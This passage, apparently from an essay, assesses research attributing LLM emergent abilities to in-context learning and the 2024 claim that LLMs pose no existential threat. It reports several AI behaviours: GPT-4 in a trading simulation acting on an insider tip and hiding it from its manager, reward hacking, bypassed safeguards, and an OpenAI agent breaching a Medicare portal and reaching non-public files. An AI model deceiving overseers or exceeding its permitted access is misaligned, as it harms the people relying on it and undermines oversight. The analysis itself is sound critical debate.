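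Another study with the UKP Lab, *Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs* (2024), complicates the idea that a person has to supply the direction. The researchers trained models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights to write several different chains of thought (the intermediate steps before an answer) in a row, so that each new chain could build on the earlier ones. These models did better than models trained to write a single chain. The researchers attribute the gain to the models refining their earlier chains, even though every chain in the training data was correct, so none showed how to repair a mistake.

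This is compatible with context-directed extrapolation, because text that a model has just written is also context. But it weakens the claim by Bonial and colleagues that ICL always limits a model to what the user's examples show, because a model that can improve its own context can partly direct its own extrapolation.

### Other explanations of emergence

Berti and colleagues describe several rival explanations of why abilities seem to appear suddenly. The best known, from Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, is that the scoring method creates the jump. If an answer to a sum earns credit only when every digit is right, a model can improve for a long time without scoring any points. With partial credit, its scores rise more smoothly. Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can be misleading too, since a model that answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.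 Some tasks also show jumps under smoother measures.

Chance in training may be another cause. In a 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successes rose smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. Wu and Lo found that average scores can also hide progress. As models grow, their scores on hard questions can fall and then rise, while their scores on easy questions rise and then dip. The two trends cancel out until both turn upwards.

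These explanations are compatible with Tayyar Madabushi's, because they concern the shape of the curve and his concerns what the model is doing. Other research supports him more directly. Du and colleagues proposed that abilities appear once a model's error in predicting text falls below a threshold. Elhady and colleagues then gave a Llama 2 model further training in other languages, with or without some English. In Basque, the two versions predicted text almost equally well, but the one trained without English did worse on other tasks. It had lost nearly all of its ICL within the first 2,000 steps, long before its scores fell behind, as one would expect if those abilities depend on ICL.

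Research on the internal workings of models is harder to reconcile with his account. Yang and colleagues found parts of LLMs that turn words into abstract variables, find the pattern among them, and turn the result back into words. Their decoder identified the variable with more than 98% accuracy for words it had not been trained on. The mechanism appeared in three model families with 2 to 72 billion weights but was weak or missing in the much smaller GPT-2 models. Niu and colleagues may still be right that models do better with common tokens, but a procedure that works on variables is closer to a symbolic algorithm than their conclusion allows.

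How much a model depends on its training text also seems to vary by task. Wang and colleagues found that as Pythia models grew, their answers to factual questions followed the frequency of related phrases in the training data more closely, while the link weakened for translation and maths problems. A theory of priors fits the results on facts well but those on reasoning less well, unless "prior" also covers general methods learned from many different texts.

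Berti and colleagues also doubt that the 2024 study still describes current models. They cite later systems such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on the GSM8K maths problems, and OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science questions. High scores alone don't show how a model reached its answers, so they can't refute an explanation of how models work. They are a more serious problem for anyone who uses that explanation to predict what LLMs will remain unable to do.

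## How did this research enter the debate on existential risk, and has the claim held up?

Tayyar Madabushi's explanation of emergent abilities entered the public debate almost a year before its formal publication. He and his colleagues released a first version in 2023, and that November the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, cites the study in one of its more than 270 footnotes. The footnote lists it with two other works to support the point that LLMs often solve complex problems with rules of thumb that would fail on similar problems.

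The government's writers didn't adopt his conclusion about emergence. They cited Wei and colleagues for sudden jumps in ability and Schaeffer and colleagues for doubts about those jumps, and wrote that nobody could yet reliably predict which abilities a larger model would gain. The link to Bletchley is therefore real but weak. Tayyar Madabushi has also mentioned a request for comment connected with the summit, without saying who made it.

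*ChatGPT and Language Models*, the University of Bath's notice for a talk by Tayyar Madabushi on 17 April 2024, mentions the government's discussion paper and then "one of the foundational research works" for the summit. The phrase most naturally refers to the government's paper, though it could be misread as describing his study. By then he had also presented the research at the Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, and to the US Army Research Laboratory, where Bonial works. The talk's title referred to a "potential existential threat to humanity". In the abstract he promised to explain why world leaders feared such a threat, but he did not yet say they were wrong.

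### The statement of August 2024

He did so four months later, when the study appeared at the ACL's annual conference. The University of Bath (2024) announced that LLMs "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat.

The argument addresses the fear that as models grow, they might gain abilities nobody foresaw, including reasoning and planning, and that some of these might be dangerous. The researchers had found no emergent reasoning, only in-context learning, memory and skill with language. Tayyar Madabushi concluded that a model won't "go away and do something completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". The university added that LLMs were "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", and that companies could go on deploying them without safety concerns. It also predicted that larger models would get better at writing and following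 detailed prompts, but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills".

Tayyar Madabushi accepted that people could misuse LLMs, for example to create fake news or commit fraud. But he called regulation based on existential threats premature, and thought that talk of such threats slowed adoption of the technology and drew attention away from real problems.

Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful in the same announcement. She said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence didn't support the supposed emergence of complex thinking skills tied to specific threats. That is much closer to what the experiments could show. But she went beyond the evidence when she added that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all", because the study compared finished models and didn't try to control their training.

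Press coverage lost much of this care. New Atlas asked whether AI poses an existential threat and reported the researchers' answer as "no". According to GZERO's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?*, the study had found that artificial intelligence in general poses no existential risk. IFLScience repeated the forecast about reasoning almost word for word. The summary in DailyAI's *Study challenges the narrative of AI posing an ‘existential threat’* (2024) was narrower because it referred to what current LLMs can't do. Reporters stretched a claim about LLMs into one about all AI, but the strong conclusion was already in the university's first sentence.

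Tayyar Madabushi (2025) also repeated the claim in a Bath policy blog post, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, writing that LLMs pose no such threat and that no evidence suggests one is imminent. He allowed that "a completely different technology" might be dangerous one day, but saw no sign that this was likely or even possible. He argued that policymakers should deal with existing harms, above all cheap and fluent propaganda. Among other things, he suggested that social platforms make posts less visible unless verified sources back them up, though he recognised that this would raise free speech problems.

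This post from February 2025 appears to be his last public statement on the question, and his clearest explanation of why ICL should rule out autonomy. To complete tasks from examples, a model needs explicit and clear instructions for all but the most obvious ones. In his view, a system that depends on instructions in this way doesn't set out to do things by itself.

### Does safety follow from in-context learning?

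Readers had challenged this step long before the university's announcement. In an online discussion of the 2023 version, one argued that the finding, if correct, made the situation more worrying. If most surprising abilities come from ICL, then people who experiment with prompts can probably draw out many more without further training. One of the paper's authors replied, evidently Tayyar Madabushi, since a forum user page under his name carries the same replies.

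He answered that ICL becomes more expressive as models grow, and that this growth is predictable, so it gives no reason to expect "unknowable" capabilities such as deception and planning. But ICL can improve predictably and still produce abilities that nobody predicted. GPT-3's developers hadn't foreseen PaLM's success on the word-meaning test, even if ICL completely explains it. A dangerous ability could arise in the same way, and the theory doesn't help anyone predict it.

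In the forum discussion, Tayyar Madabushi also addressed deception, bringing up a report in which GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulation. Under pressure to make money, the model traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. He attributed this to careful prompt engineering, "not an active attempt by GPT to 'deceive'". The prompts did create the situation, but nobody had told the model to lie.

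His own theory explains the result rather well. The training data must contain many stories of people who break a rule under pressure and cover it up, and a model that extends such patterns when the context calls for them will sometimes cover things up as well. The manager loses the same money whether or not the model intends to deceive. Bonial and colleagues still make a version of his argument in 2026, writing that many "strategic" behaviours can come from prompts that elicit particular priors, which reduces the need to attribute intent to models. This may be right about intent, but it doesn't change the behaviour.

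Another problem is that companies can train models to reason instead of waiting for reasoning to emerge. Berti and colleagues describe large reasoning models, whose developers strengthen reasoning with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and extra computation when the model answers. They also link growing autonomy to deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

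Tayyar Madabushi told a forum reader that a model trained on natural language inference may become excellent at it, but that this wouldn't show an inherent ability to reason. That is a fair rule for deciding what counts as emergent, but it has little bearing on danger, because a skill that a company deliberately trained into a model is just as usable as one that appeared unexpectedly.

People can also give a model goals. In 2023 the UK government described how AutoGPT, a program built around GPT-4, prompts the model to draw up a plan and then carry it out step by step, using tools such as a web browser. After the first instruction, the program writes the prompts, so it needs a model that follows instructions well. Tayyar Madabushi agreed with a forum reader that LLMs "start computing only when we prompt". That is true, but a program like AutoGPT can keep prompting a model for hours without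 anyone present.

The government's writers reasoned that AI would need both the disposition and the capability to reduce human control by its own actions. The disposition could come from unintended goals or from a person who asks for it, for instance by telling a system to preserve itself. The 2024 study doesn't cover the second route, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe. This doesn't establish that one is coming, and the writers called the whole scenario controversial and noted that many experts consider it very unlikely.

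The claim also rests on the assumption that a model is safe if it does what its prompt requires, but that depends on who writes the prompt. Tayyar Madabushi accepts this for fake news and fraud, but gives no reason why misuse would be limited to them. The discussion paper also covers cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons, although it notes that experts disagree about how large the biological risk is. Developers also can't count on models to follow their rules, since users had already found simple wordings that bypassed the models' safeguards.

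Tayyar Madabushi's later work gives another reason to doubt the word "predictable". Bonial and colleagues warn that small changes in context can activate the wrong priors. They advise organisations to keep prompts fixed where possible, test deployed systems regularly, and require human involvement in high-impact decisions. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with deployment "without safety concerns".

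The argument does count against one fear, that an LLM will develop plans of its own merely because someone made it bigger. People really held this fear, and Tayyar Madabushi points out that worries about emergent abilities had contributed to calls for a six-month pause in AI development. If it were the only ground for regulation, his case would be fairly good, although it would still rest on models weaker than GPT-4, which had been out for more than a year. But the other routes don't depend on emergence, and a lack of evidence about them in one study doesn't rule them out.

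### The forecast about reasoning

The forecast is easier to check than the claim about existential risk because it concerns what models can do. It still looked defensible a few months after the announcement. In January 2025, Bigoulaeva and colleagues cited research in which GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, failed at tasks that required reasoning and planning. But their own experiments used much smaller models, so they had to rely on other people's tests of the strongest ones.

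By October 2026 the forecast had failed. The clearest case is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that all its conditions are met at once. Each condition offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible settings, so checking them all quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows.

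Cleverer methods all still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some fixed number $c$ above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. Researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard.

The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so no fixed $c$ can work. The method also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

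An OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that OpenAI's algorithm works for conditions of any fixed length, with an exponent of roughly $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. The saving becomes large only for enormous formulas, so the algorithm won't be used for practical problems such as train scheduling soon. But its reasoning overturned an assumption that specialists had relied on for 27 years.

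This could still be called extrapolation from training data in a loose sense. Anthropic's paper has 92 references, and the model presumably learned a great deal from earlier mathematics, as any mathematician does. But the training data can't have contained the answer, and much of what it contained on the subject would have treated the hypothesis as a working assumption. Bonial and colleagues explain much of what in-context learning achieves by saying that a person supplies the pattern through well-chosen examples, but nobody did that here.

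The forecast could be defended in two ways, but both make it useless as reassurance. One is to say that "complex reasoning" means something else, perhaps a general ability that works equally well in social situations and in mathematics. The other is to point out that the university ruled out new skills only "without explicit instruction", and that somebody presumably chose the problem. But if a system told only what to look for can find an algorithm that experts had failed to find for decades, needing an instruction does little to limit it.

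### Agents, tools and the claim as people heard it

The mathematics is evidence of ability but not of harm. The case most relevant to harm is from Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. The federal government learned of the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

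In *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, White attributes the breach to one of OpenAI's "rogue agents". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament and described new internal measures against such agents. The breach was minor and doesn't refute the claim that LLMs pose no existential threat. It does contradict the assurance that a model won't do something unexpected and potentially dangerous. It also doesn't fit the only category of danger that Tayyar Madabushi had accepted, in which a person misuses a model that follows instructions.

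The Australian government responded with plans for the kind of regulation whose urgency the 2024 statement had played down. Information Age reports that a new AI safety regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. A review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Tayyar Madabushi could consistently support these measures, since they respond to an actual incident rather than a hypothetical catastrophe. But the system behind the incident acted on its own, which is also what people who worry about loss of control fear.

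His best reply is that the theory was never about agents. In the revision dated 22 October 2026, Bonial and colleagues explain that they leave out agents and tools because extra memory, feedback and explicit computation "can materially alter model capability". They also hope that showing the limits of plain LLMs will encourage work on such systems. This is a reasonable boundary for a scientific theory, since an explanation of how a model uses its prompt doesn't have to cover everything that engineers might later connect to the model.

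The reply is a much weaker defence of the public claim of 2024. The university's announcement began with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already enabled to browse the web and run code in 2023. The exclusion therefore leaves out ChatGPT, the best-known product that the announcement was meant to reassure people about. The distinction was already known by then, because the government's paper for Bletchley had discussed agents and tools at length. Tayyar Madabushi knew that paper and mentions it in his biography.

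His 2025 blog post is even harder to defend. In it, he allowed for the possibility of danger only from "a completely different technology". But an agent is usually an LLM with some software around it, and according to the account he now co-signs, that software can change what the model is able to do. Danger might therefore require only an LLM with added software, which companies were already selling when he wrote the post.

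It's less clear whether the exclusion protects the forecast about reasoning. Bonial and colleagues include "thinking" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so extra training alone doesn't put a model outside their theory, but tools would. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm had tools or worked as an agent. If it produced only text, the result falls within the theory, and Bonial and colleagues would have to explain it as an extension of priors. They dated their revision six days after the model found the algorithm and five days before Anthropic published it.
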